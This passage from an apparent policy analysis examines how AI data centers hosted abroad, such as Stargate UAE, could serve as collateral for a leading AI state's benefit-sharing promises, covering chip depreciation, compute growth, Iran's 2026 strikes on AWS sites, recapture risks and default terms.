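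Actual growth has been closer to tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI has put the average since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. Growth now seems a little slower, with a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* putting it at 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown. These are world figures, but 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so American compute has probably grown at a similar rate.

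| What grows | Growth in a year | Half-life of a fixed site's share |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2-fold | 12 months |
| World AI compute, latest estimate | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| World AI compute, 2025 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024 and 2025 | about 4-fold | 6 months |
| World capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |

The last row shows how much work chips can do for AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks. That depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. New chips have improved more in those respects, so older ones fall behind faster at this work.

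Stargate UAE has shrunk relative to the world's AI compute before opening. Its 200-megawatt first stage equals about 1.3 percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing at the recent rate, the total will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with some 38 million in the United States. The first stage would then equal about 0.7 percent of American compute. If American compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, that figure would fall to 0.25 percent by the end of 2027 and 0.1 percent by the end of 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about eight times as much computing power as the first stage will have.

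OpenAI has more to lose than the country does. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. If that quadruples again in 2026, the first stage will make up almost 4 percent of the total, and less than 1 percent after another year of the same growth.

Negotiators should not use the computing power of the largest single data center in these calculations. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months, a rate of 3.3-fold a year. This growth reflects how companies concentrate their chips, and it could stay fast even if total computing power grew slowly.

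### Aging of the hosted chips

Chips lose value partly because they wear out, but mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that performance per chip in leading clusters rose 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a new chip is about four times as fast as one bought three years earlier. The chips the United States approved for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025 were GB300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation (Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026)). Nvidia has since begun shipping the next generation, Rubin.

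Estimates of how long AI chips stay useful differ. Companies usually write them off over four to six years, but the investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic. According to the National Law Review, he estimates that the longer schedules could overstate the major cloud companies' profits by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replies that its customers base their schedules on how long the chips actually last. The research firm Alpine Macro also considers the fears overstated, according to a note cited in Fortune (2025).

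The companies' own estimates of how long their equipment lasts are weak evidence, because a longer depreciation schedule raises reported profit. Meta's extension of its schedule to 5.5 years cut its depreciation expense by $2.92 billion in 2025, while Amazon shortened its schedule for some servers from six years to five, according to company filings quoted by Hudson Labs.

Fortune (2026) quotes another investor, Brightman, who also thinks the chips' real lives are much shorter than five or six years. He treats hardware as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price. That test is right for someone deciding whether to buy chips, but a leader facing forfeiture has already paid for them, so it loses whatever they earn above their running costs. Chips can therefore still work as collateral after they are no longer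 worth buying.

Rental prices give more direct evidence, and they currently point to a longer life. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that opened in 2024, and part of its newer neighbor, Colossus 2. Scarcity probably explains much of this, so prices could drop quickly once supply catches up.

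A site's usefulness as collateral depends on what it would be worth a few years after the signing. A $30 billion site might have $23 billion of chips and $7 billion of buildings and equipment, roughly the split estimated for Stargate UAE. The calculations here assume that the buildings and equipment keep their value. Epoch AI says that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If the old chips lose value only because newer ones are more cost-effective, the site is worth $17.5 billion after three years. If they lose a fifth of their original value each year, it is worth about $16 billion. If they are worthless after three years, the site is worth $7 billion.

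The site's monetary value thus halves in roughly one and a half to four years, much more slowly than its share of the leader's compute. Epoch AI found that older generations of chips tend to fall below half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after they come out. But Nvidia keeps selling each generation after its release, so that figure would overstate how long a cluster that never grows keeps its share.

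### Time needed to build a replacement

In the earlier example, a site that cost $30 billion and earned $10 billion a year took two years to replace, so losing it cost the leader $50 billion. The loss falls to $40 billion if rebuilding takes one year and to $35 billion if it takes six months. The leader still has to pay for the new site, however fast construction becomes.

Large American sites take 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, though the one-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2 (Epoch AI). SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) finds that construction has become five months faster, based on 138 American projects. SynMax monitors building sites by satellite and sells the data, and its result covers only projects that broke ground.

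These times leave out much of the wait, because Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or permits show that a company has begun clearing land or building. By then the company may have spent years securing power. Projects waiting to connect to the American grid total about 2,300 gigawatts, according to The National. Where Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, so small differences between sites mean little.

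Construction at the Emirati site seems to be about as fast as at the quicker American ones, though the site is much smaller so far. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), Greg Jasmin, an executive at the site's developer, Khazna, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about 12 months of the announcement. Jasmin has an interest in describing the project as fast. If both buildings open in December 2026, the first 200 megawatts will have taken about 19 months from the announcement.

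A leader that prepares for a default can shorten the wait considerably, for example by keeping empty buildings with power and cooling at home so that it has to wait only for chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months in early 2025 to turn delivered hardware into a working service, and only weeks by the end of that year. The calculation should therefore use the time the leader would need with its existing reserves, which may be much shorter than the time to build from scratch.

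Some countries can build reserves more easily than others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centers would use about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of the United Kingdom's. A British or French leader would find a lost site harder to replace at home than a Japanese one would, so a gigawatt hosted abroad would keep its value as collateral for longer.

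### Work moved before a default

A leader that plans to default can first move its work to other sites. This requires spare capacity, which a leader whose compute is growing fast gets by waiting days or months. The leader could send new work to the new chips and let the existing work at the hosted site finish, without a visible evacuation.

The nearest recent example is xAI's deal to rent all of Colossus 1, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic while planning to expand Colossus 2. Whatever xAI had been running at Colossus 1 presumably moved or stopped. This was an ordinary business decision, but a state preparing to default could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI also each rent from several cloud companies, which gives them more places to send their work.

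The host could look for a fall in the site's power use, but a careful leader could hide the move by running worthless calculations on the old chips. The leader could also sell the chips to a local company before defaulting, and so avoid both the replacement cost and the lost output.

The next table follows the $50 billion example for three years. It adds the changes one at a time and assumes that the site's output is worth $10 billion each year.

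| Situation | Leader's loss from forfeiture |
|---|---|
| At the signing | $50 billion |
| After three years, with chips that have become cheaper to replace | $37.5 billion |
| The same, if rebuilding takes one year instead of two | $27.5 billion |
| The same, if the leader has also moved 80 percent of the work | $19.5 billion |

Growth elsewhere makes it easier to move the work and makes the loss a smaller fraction of what the leader has. It isn't in the table because it doesn't directly change the price of the site.

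### The coverage period

The coverage period is the time during which the leader expects to lose more by defaulting than it would gain. Let L0 be the expected loss at the signing, allowing for the chance that the host does nothing, and let G0 be the gain from default. The loss shrinks at a continuous rate d and the gain grows at a rate h. After t years, they are:

L0 × e^(−dt) and G0 × e^(ht)

Default starts to pay when the two are equal. Taking logarithms and solving for the time gives:

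T = ln(L0/G0) / (d + h)

Suppose the loss starts at four times the gain, the loss halves every year, and the gain doubles every year. Both rates are ln 2, or about 0.69, so T is ln 4 divided by their sum, 1.39, which is one year. After that year, a loss that started at $40 billion and a gain that started at $10 billion are both $20 billion.

Doubling the collateral adds only six months, because the ratio of loss to gain falls by a factor of four each year. For three years of coverage, the loss would have to start at 64 times the gain, or $640 billion in this example. Slowing the fall in this ratio works much better. If the promised payment is a fixed sum, so that the gain stays at $10 billion, the original $40 billion lasts two years. With a growing gain, two years of coverage would take four times as much collateral.

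The leader's ability to move work elsewhere is hard to fit into this formula because moving it would reduce the loss suddenly. One way to include it is to subtract from L0 whatever loss the leader could avoid by moving the work. If that halves L0, coverage in the example falls from one year to six months.

The formula also shows that if the collateral only just matches the gain from defaulting, the leader gains by defaulting as soon as the chips begin to age. In the earlier example, a $30 billion site was just enough to secure a promise of $1.5 billion a year forever, so L0 equals G0 and T is zero. The same site could secure a promise of $500 million a year, which is worth $10 billion, for roughly two to six years, depending on how fast the chips lose value.

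Promises with an end date are easier to cover, since the amount still owed shrinks as the leader pays. The promise of $10 billion a year for ten years was worth $77 billion at signing, which 2.6 gigawatts of data centers could match. To exceed the remaining debt on every payment day, the collateral would have to start at about $120 billion, or 4 gigawatts, if the chips lost value only because new ones became cheaper. If the chips were worthless after three years, it would have to start at about $290 billion, or nearly 10 gigawatts. In practice, the leader would probably replace the chips before then, and the agreement could require it to.

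### Keeping the hosted share constant

The leader could instead expand the site in step with its own total compute. If that total doubles every year, a 1-gigawatt site would have to grow to 2 gigawatts after one year, 4 after two and 8 after three, which is more than the 5 gigawatts planned for the whole campus near Abu Dhabi. An 8-gigawatt site running at full load would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year, or about 40 percent of the electricity the UAE consumed in 2025.

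This assumes that a gigawatt always supports the same amount of compute, but newer chips do more with the same power. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's power capacity tripled while its compute roughly quadrupled, which implies that each new gigawatt did about a third more work than one a year older. With that improvement, the host would need about 4.6 gigawatts after three years of doubling, if it kept the old chips running. But compute has been growing faster than that, and at 2.6-fold growth a year the host would need about 9 gigawatts even with the more efficient chips.

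Adding capacity becomes a much heavier burden for the host, which must supply the land and electricity, but not for the leader, because the hosted part stays the same fraction of the total. Spreading the additions over several hosts would reduce the burden on each.

If the leader has promised a fixed payment, it only has to maintain the site's monetary value. With $23 billion of chips that last three to five years, that means replacing about $5 billion to $8 billion of them a year. A company that wanted to keep its customers might do this anyway.

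### Whether better software makes up for the decline

One objection is that software also improves. If the same chip can do twice as much useful work next year, the leader may lose more if it is shut down, even though the site has become a smaller part of the total. Software has improved a lot. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, though cheaper and better chips account for some of this.

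A chip that does more work may not earn more, because competition can force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Dividing OpenAI's annualized revenue by Epoch AI's estimates of its compute gives about $20,000 per H100-equivalent in 2023, $15,000 in 2024 and $12,000 in 2025. Revenue per H100-equivalent fell even though software improved. This calculation is crude because OpenAI uses much of its compute for research that earns nothing immediately.

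The trend may have reversed in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, while its spending on compute was reportedly due to double between the first and second quarters. Together with the higher rental prices, this makes the objection plausible for now. If the value of a chip's work and the cost-effectiveness of new chips both rise 30 percent a year, an old chip roughly keeps its monetary value until it wears out.

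The effect of better software depends on the promise. A fixed payment doesn't grow as software improves, so the leader's loss should be measured in money. More productive chips then extend the coverage period, possibly for as long as the chips last.

If the leader promises a share of its AI income, more productive chips do not help. Let each unit of compute earn a, with H units at the hosted site and C units in total. A forfeiture that stops the site for one year costs the leader a × H in output. If the leader promised a fraction s of its income, defaulting saves it s × a × C a year. Dividing the loss by the saving gives:

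H / (s × C)

The productivity term, a, cancels out because better software raises the promised payment and the loss equally. Only the hosted share, H/C, matters. Suppose the leader hosts 5 percent of its compute abroad and promises 1 percent of its income. Stopping the site for a year initially costs the leader as much as five years of payments. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the site does not grow, a year-long stoppage costs only as much as one year of payments after about 20 months. This estimate ignores replacement cost, which adds to the collateral's value at first but also shrinks relative to the leader's growing income.

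The hosted share is also the better measure for a promise to share technology that could change who is ahead, or not to exploit dominance. The leader then cares about its position relative to others, and losing a site may delay its progress by only a few hours even if the site earns more money. The delay roughly halves when the share halves.

The objection also assumes that old chips benefit from new software as much as new chips do. The much faster growth of capacity for AI agents suggests that old chips may benefit less, at least if future models need more memory or faster links than the hosted chips have.

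### If AI speeds up construction and chip production

Powerful AI could speed up all these changes at once. It might design better chips, plan construction, run factories and raise the income that the leader would keep by defaulting. If the leader's total compute and AI income both grew tenfold a year, a fixed amount of hosted compute would halve as a share of the total in 3.6 months. If the leader's loss from defaulting fell in proportion to that share, and its gain grew in proportion to its AI income, collateral initially worth four times the gain would deter default for 3.6 months. Doubling the collateral would add less than two months.

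Physical limits would slow the collateral's loss of value. The research firm TrendForce estimates that by 2030, data centers' worldwide demand for power could exceed available grid capacity by more than 250 gigawatts. AI might find ways to use existing grids better, but workers would still have to build turbines and power lines. A leader short of power at home would value a working site abroad more.

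In 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, limited chip production more than the supply of processors did, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Memory can hold back a whole country's chip industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. AI could improve the output of existing factories fairly quickly, but new factories would still need buildings and specialized machines.

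Money may slow growth sooner. Investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of American GDP. Epoch AI argues that the top AI companies can keep quadrupling their compute for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's supply. To sustain that pace afterward, investment would have to more than double each year, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five large American technology companies were already on course to start spending more than their operating cash flow in late 2026, although the group doubts that financing will be the immediate obstacle.

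Suppose spending stays flat after 2026 and chips continue to become 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The world's compute would then grow about 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. If the amount of hosted compute stayed fixed, its share of the world's compute would fall to about 35 percent of its starting level by the end of 2028, compared with 15 percent if the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year. A slowdown in AI investment would make the collateral last longer, but it would also be a sign that there is less AI income to share.

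These limits matter most if the leader cannot overcome them before it defaults. If powerful AI eventually removes them, past growth rates will be a poor guide when the beneficiary relies on the collateral most. A cautious negotiator would calculate the coverage period at both the current growth rate and a much higher one.

### The host's incentive to act early

A host can make the same estimate. If it expects the leader to default once the chips are worth too little to deter default, it may prefer to seize them while they are still valuable.

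Suppose the chips are worth $15 billion to the host today and lose half their value each year, and seizing them costs the host $5 billion in lost trade and goodwill. The leader pays the host $4 billion a year until the leader defaults. Seizing the chips now gains the host $10 billion. If the host expects a default in one year, waiting gains it $4 billion in payments and then $2.5 billion from seizing the older chips, or $6.5 billion in total. If it expects a default in two years, waiting gains it $8 billion in payments, and the chips are no longer worth seizing. The host therefore waits only if it expects the payments to last more than two and a half years.

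The leader may foresee this too. If it thinks the host is about to seize the site, it no longer expects keeping its promise to protect the chips, so it may stop paying or move its work sooner. Each side's fear can make the agreement break down earlier, even if neither wanted that at the start. Preventive war, as Patell and Guest describe it, follows the same logic, since a state that expects to become weaker has a reason to act while it still can.

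The danger of early seizure is greatest when the chips are worth much more to the host than the payments it expects. It is smaller if the leader can disable the chips remotely, because the host would then gain little by seizing them. Larger initial payments also help in this example, provided the host believes more will follow.

A host that could only shut the site down would gain nothing directly by doing so early. It could still use its fading leverage to demand a larger stake or an advance payment. Such a demand might be reasonable if the site had plainly become too small, but it could look like extortion to a leader that had never missed a payment. Agreeing beforehand on rules for adding collateral would make such a dispute less likely.

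### What a short coverage period can still achieve

A guarantee that lasts two years is useful if the beneficiary can use the time well. In their discussion of restraint, Patell and Guest suggest returning the escrowed resources a fixed time after AI reaches an agreed threshold. During that period, the United States would have reason to behave well, and other states could negotiate a new international order or advance their own AI.

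Beneficiaries of a sharing promise could likewise ask for most of the money while the collateral is still valuable. At $30 billion per gigawatt, three annual payments of $10 billion would buy roughly a gigawatt of data centers on their own territory. The leader could not take those back just by stopping payments, though it might cut off updates or spare parts. Beneficiaries could also spend the money on power plants or education, which would keep their value longer than data centers.

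The leader could make its remaining obligations small by the time the coverage period ends. If it promised $20 billion over two years and the collateral kept its value for three, a leader that paid on schedule would owe nothing before the collateral weakened. But if it promised to share AI income for decades, it would have to renew the collateral many times, and it might stop once it no longer needed the beneficiaries.

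### Indicators to track

Negotiators can update the coverage period from public data, supplemented by measurements at the hosted site. Chip sales are the best source of data on growth, because Epoch AI's directory of data centers covers only about 44 percent of global AI compute. Sales also show growth in advance, since Epoch AI estimates that chips take roughly one or two quarters to go into operation. By that estimate, between 12 million and 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

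| Indicator | Recent reading | Change that would shorten coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total AI compute | About 2.6-fold a year | Faster growth in chip sales, especially in the leader's country |
| Rental price of older chips | AI chip prices in general up about 30 percent in early 2026 | A sustained fall |
| Useful life of chips in company accounts | Four to six years | More cuts like Amazon's |
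| Time to build a gigawatt in the United States | 1 to 3.6 years, excluding much of the wait for power | Shorter grid queues, or powered buildings standing empty |
| Supply of memory and advanced packaging | The main limits on chip output in 2025 | An end to the shortages |
| Power use and type of work at the hosted site | No public figures for Stargate UAE | A fall in power use, or customers moving elsewhere |
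| Leader's gain from default | Depends on the promise | Promised payments growing faster than the collateral |

A change in one indicator may not matter much. But the beneficiary should recalculate how long the collateral will keep its value, before the next payment is due, if chip sales jump, rental prices for older chips fall, and the hosted site's power use drops in the same few months.

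## Planning for attack by others and recapture by the leader

A third state can destroy the collateral, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it struck American data centers in the Gulf. The leader might also use force, either to take the chips back or to stop the host from acting.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, its drones struck two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region went offline. A zone is one or more data centers, and customers can spread their work across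 zones in case one fails. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider.

Besides the damage from the explosions, power failed and water from firefighting ruined more equipment. At the end of April AWS expected repairs to take several months and stopped billing the affected customers. A chip shortage and the risk of new strikes might delay repairs even further, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

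AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE but gave no completion date, and it said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

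Iran has given several reasons for attacking Amazon. Its Revolutionary Guards said the Bahrain data center "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). In early April, they described an attack there as retaliation for assassinations of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain because American aircraft had bombed an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant. Nobody had independently verified this claim, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. AWS's Bahrain region had already been offline since April.

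A data center that matters enough to the leader to be good collateral is also a good target for the leader's enemies. Keeping military work off the site might reduce the danger. NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain* reports that Tehran regards any facility in the Middle East that the American military uses for strikes on Iran as a legitimate target. But an enemy would have little reason to believe an assurance that the site does no military work.

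### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

In September Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the whole 5-gigawatt project. It would probably build a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground, instead of one campus. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also included missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

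G42 said that work is going to plan, which could still be true, and that the details were under continuous review. The first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection, and only the later phases would move. The part of the project nearest completion would therefore remain at a location Iran has publicized. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan.

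The war has not stopped construction in the region. In late October, EnterpriseAM cited figures of about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity in the Middle East and another 2.2 gigawatts under construction. At a conference on 17 November, government and technology leaders argued that how fast the UAE expands would depend on planning power and security together from the start, according to TradeArabia's *UAE’s AI build-out 'depends on a united approach to power, security'* (2026).

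### Collateral lost without a default

Suppose a leader has a $30 billion site abroad and owes a $20 billion payment next year. If the host is certain to act on a default, the leader pays, because defaulting would save it $20 billion but lose it the $30 billion site. If an enemy destroys the site first, the leader can default and save $20 billion without losing anything more. The beneficiary then has no guarantee, even though the leader and the host have both kept their word.

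The leader may also feel released from its promise. It could argue that the host failed to protect the site, or that both sides assumed peace when they made the bargain. The parties can rule out these arguments in the agreement and require the leader to replace the lost compute, but nothing enforces that duty either once the collateral is gone.

The prospect of an attack weakens the deterrent before any attack happens. If the payment is due now, and the leader believes there is a 40 percent chance that an enemy will soon destroy the site whatever the leader does, the site is worth only about $18 billion to the leader. The leader would then give up the site to save $20 billion.

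War insurance can solve this problem if it covers enemy attacks but not forfeiture after a default. A leader that paid what it promised would keep either the site or the insurance money, so default would again cost it the full $30 billion. But insurance also gives the leader less reason to protect the site. An attack costs the leader $30 billion and frees it from paying $20 billion, so it ends up $10 billion worse off without insurance but $20 billion better off if insurance covers the loss. A leader whose forces help defend the host could then leave the site exposed by sending its interceptors elsewhere. The insurer could remove this incentive by paying for replacement chips in a host country or by paying the money into a fund for the beneficiaries.

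An attack also gives the leader an innocent reason to move its work elsewhere. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS advised customers to move to other regions after the first Bahrain zone failed, and that most did so before the second failed. A leader planning to default could use a nearby strike to explain an evacuation that would otherwise alarm the host. It could then blame the security situation for slow repairs, and the beneficiary would struggle to tell whether the leader was being cautious or stalling.

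### Disputes over the cause of an outage

AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck one of its Emirati data centers, causing sparks and a fire. According to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, Amazon did not initially confirm that an Iranian attack had caused the outage. The fire department had shut off the power and the generators, and AWS was waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

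That was a sensible response to a fire. But if the data center had been collateral, a local authority would have switched off the leader's machines and kept the leader from restarting them, which could look much like a forfeiture to observers elsewhere.

The cause of damage outside the site can be even harder to establish. In 2024 four undersea cables in the Red Sea were cut, disrupting about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises* notes that Yemen's Houthis deny accusations that they were responsible, and that dragging anchors can also damage cables there. A leader that lost its connection to a foreign data center could not use the chips there, even if they still worked.

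A host could disguise a shutdown as sabotage by a third party to put pressure on the leader, and a leader could shut down its own site, accuse the host and stop paying. An independent inspector with access to power meters, cameras and network records would settle many of these disputes. The parties could also agree that the leader keeps paying and the host leaves the chips alone until the inspector reports.

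### Whether dispersal and hardening keep the host in control

Spreading the data centers across several sites protects the collateral if an attacker can reach only a few of them. If the leader divides $30 billion of data centers equally among five sites and an attacker destroys one, the remaining $24 billion still secures the $20 billion payment. If the attacker destroys two, only $18 billion remains, which is less than the payment.

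AWS's losses suggest that plans should allow for several hits. Iran knocked out two of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once, and the damage in Bahrain was more than AWS's backup arrangements could withstand. Spreading data centers across neighboring countries may not help much, since AzerNEWS lists six countries in the region that Iran attacked after the July escalation.

Chips training a large model must constantly exchange data, and Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that spreading them over distant sites slows training and raises its cost. Dispersal affects customer service less because each site can answer requests on its own. This is another reason to prefer using the collateral data centers for customer-facing work.

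Basic hardening is cheap compared with the chips. EnterpriseAM reports that advanced security can add up to 5 percent to construction costs. At Khazna's building prices, 5 percent would be $400 million to $600 million per gigawatt. Tunnels and interceptors could cost much more.

Some protections against attack could weaken the host's control. Backup generators keep the machines running after a missile hits a power line, but also after the host cuts the supply. The host would then have to enter the site and stop the generators, as the Emirati fire department did in March, or block fuel deliveries. Underground halls with few entrances are easier to defend, which helps the host resist both the enemy and the leader if its own forces guard them, but helps keep the host out if the guards are the leader's contractors.

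If the leader's chips at the mountain sites shared power and cooling with the host's military systems, the host could hardly shut off the chips without disrupting those systems too. Spreading the chips across many sites is a smaller obstacle, because the host could cut power to every site with one order to the utilities. But if the host had to enter the sites one by one, the first shutdown would warn the leader that more were coming.

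### Recapture by force

Patell and Guest partly address the risk of recapture by arguing that the United States would have to strike the adversary and the holder at once, because the holder might destroy the assets as soon as it noticed the attack on the adversary. If each strike had an independent 80 percent chance of success, there would be a 64 percent chance that both succeeded.

A promise to share benefits loses most of this protection, because the leader can break it without attacking anyone. The host would get no warning from a war elsewhere, and it would be the only target. The leader could also retake the site first and then miss the payment. Its chance of retaking the site would return to 80 percent. Dividing the collateral among three hosts would lower the chance of retaking all of it to 51 percent, provided that each host would destroy its share if the leader attacked another.

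The leader would have less to gain, however. In the case that Patell and Guest describe, it is already at war, so retaking the chips may do it little additional harm. To escape a payment, it would have to start a conflict with a partner. In the $30 billion example, an 80 percent chance of recapture cuts the expected loss from default to $6 billion. Default saves $20 billion, so the leader gains overall if the attack costs it less than $14 billion. Today the damage to trade and alliances would probably cost the United States far more than that. A dominant leader might care much less about such damage, and the beneficiary needs the collateral mainly in case the leader becomes dominant.

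Chips are also easier to ruin than to recapture in working order, as the water damage at AWS suggests. A host that could ruin them quickly would make recapture pointless. But it might ruin them by mistake, especially near an air base under attack, where an Iranian missile could look like the start of an American raid. A 2 percent chance of such a mistake each year becomes an 18 percent chance over ten years, and the leader would bear the loss even if it had kept its promise.

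A reversible lock would be safer than relying only on destroying the chips. The host could stop the chips at the first sign of trouble and destroy them only if someone was physically seizing the site. If a third country held the key needed to restart them, the leader would have to capture both the chips and the key, even if only one country hosted the chips. The chips would need a lock that the leader's own chipmaker could not bypass, and Nvidia says its current chips have no such lock.

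### Cyberattacks and threats against the host

A leader with powerful AI might prefer a cyberattack. It already operates the chips remotely, so it would probably target whatever the host would use to shut them down, such as the utility's control systems. Switches that staff can operate by hand, without any network, offer some protection.

A threat of force could stop the host just as economic threats could, even if the leader seemed unlikely to carry it out. In the earlier example, a payment for an authorized shutdown left the host $3 billion better off. If the host saw a 10 percent chance of retaliation that would cost it $50 billion, its expected loss of $5 billion would outweigh that gain. The UAE relies on American defense, so the threat there might not need to be explicit.

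More collateral would not solve the problem of recapture, because it would give the leader more reason to threaten the host. A long delay between a missed payment and forfeiture would give the leader time to prepare, but a short one would increase the risk of a hasty seizure.

### Signs that the site is insecure

An enemy's public threats are an obvious warning, particularly if the enemy has already hit similar sites nearby. A location beside a military base and dependence on one power line or cable route are also obvious warnings. Insurers may refuse to cover war damage or raise their prices sharply. After an attack, beneficiaries should worry if the leader collects insurance money without ordering replacement chips, or moves its work elsewhere without setting a return date.

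Other signs suggest that the leader could retake the site or protect it from the host. The leader's contractors may guard the entrances, or its forces may control the air defenses. Its officials may start to describe the data center as national territory that they would defend. It is also a bad sign if a shutdown test succeeds only when the backup generators are switched off, because they would be running in a real dispute.

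## Writing the terms for forfeiture, replacement and return

A host that must decide during a crisis whether the leader has defaulted, and what it may do in response, will come under pressure at every step. Written terms can settle most of these questions beforehand. The Algiers Accords of 1981 and the Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 both contain such terms. The Russian reserves that Western governments froze in 2022 show how holders behave when they never agreed terms with the owner.

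### Defining a default

The Algiers Accords, which Algeria mediated, ended the detention of 52 Americans in Iran. Algeria published the two governments' promises in the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). Iranian money in escrow would go to Iran once Algeria certified that the 52 had safely left, which anyone at the airport could see. The United States also pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, "directly or indirectly, politically or militarily". No money depended on that pledge, and the two sides would probably never have agreed on what counted as indirect intervention.

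For a promise to share benefits, a missed payment comes closest to meeting the airport test. The clause needs to specify the amount, the currency, the account and the hour payment is due. The clause can still fail if the leader pays only 95 percent or if its own sanctions law blocks the transfer, so the parties should also set the smallest shortfall that counts as a missed payment and bar the leader from using its own laws as an excuse.

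It is harder to define when the leader has withdrawn access to its models. Independent engineers could pose as ordinary customers in the beneficiary countries and run the same workload every day. The leader would be in default if the service failed for more than, say, 72 hours in a month, or performed clearly worse than the service the leader sells at home. But the leader could pass this test while using its best model itself and selling it to nobody.

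A simpler option is to charge the leader for withholding access, so that each day without access adds $3 million to its next payment. Only a failure to pay would then be a default. This works badly if the leader withholds models to keep other states weak, because it may be willing to pay.

### Who declares a default

A court would be the fairest judge, but far too slow. In September 1993, the United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the Algiers Accords had set up in The Hague, that Iran had broken one of the Accords' terms. The tribunal ruled in December 2000, in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT*. Chips would have lost most of their value during those seven years.

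A neutral state can certify a simple fact within hours, as Algeria could, though the leader may pressure the neutral state. A bank is enough for a missed payment, since it only has to certify that the money did not arrive.

The Iran nuclear agreement left the parties to judge whether Iran had complied. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the United Nations lifted sanctions that would return, or "snap back", if Iran broke the deal. Any participant could start the process of restoring them by notifying the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" (Sievers and Daws 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*). This standard was vague, but no other state had to agree that Iran's conduct met it.

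The parties soon disagreed about who counted as a participant. The United States left the agreement in 2018 but argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), that it kept a fixed right to trigger snapback. The Europeans thought it had given up that right by leaving. Russia later claimed that the Europeans had lost theirs through their own violations. A sharing agreement should therefore name the states that may declare a default, and send complaints about those states' conduct to arbitration while the default process continues. Otherwise a leader that misses a payment can delay the process by accusing those states of violations.

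### The notice period

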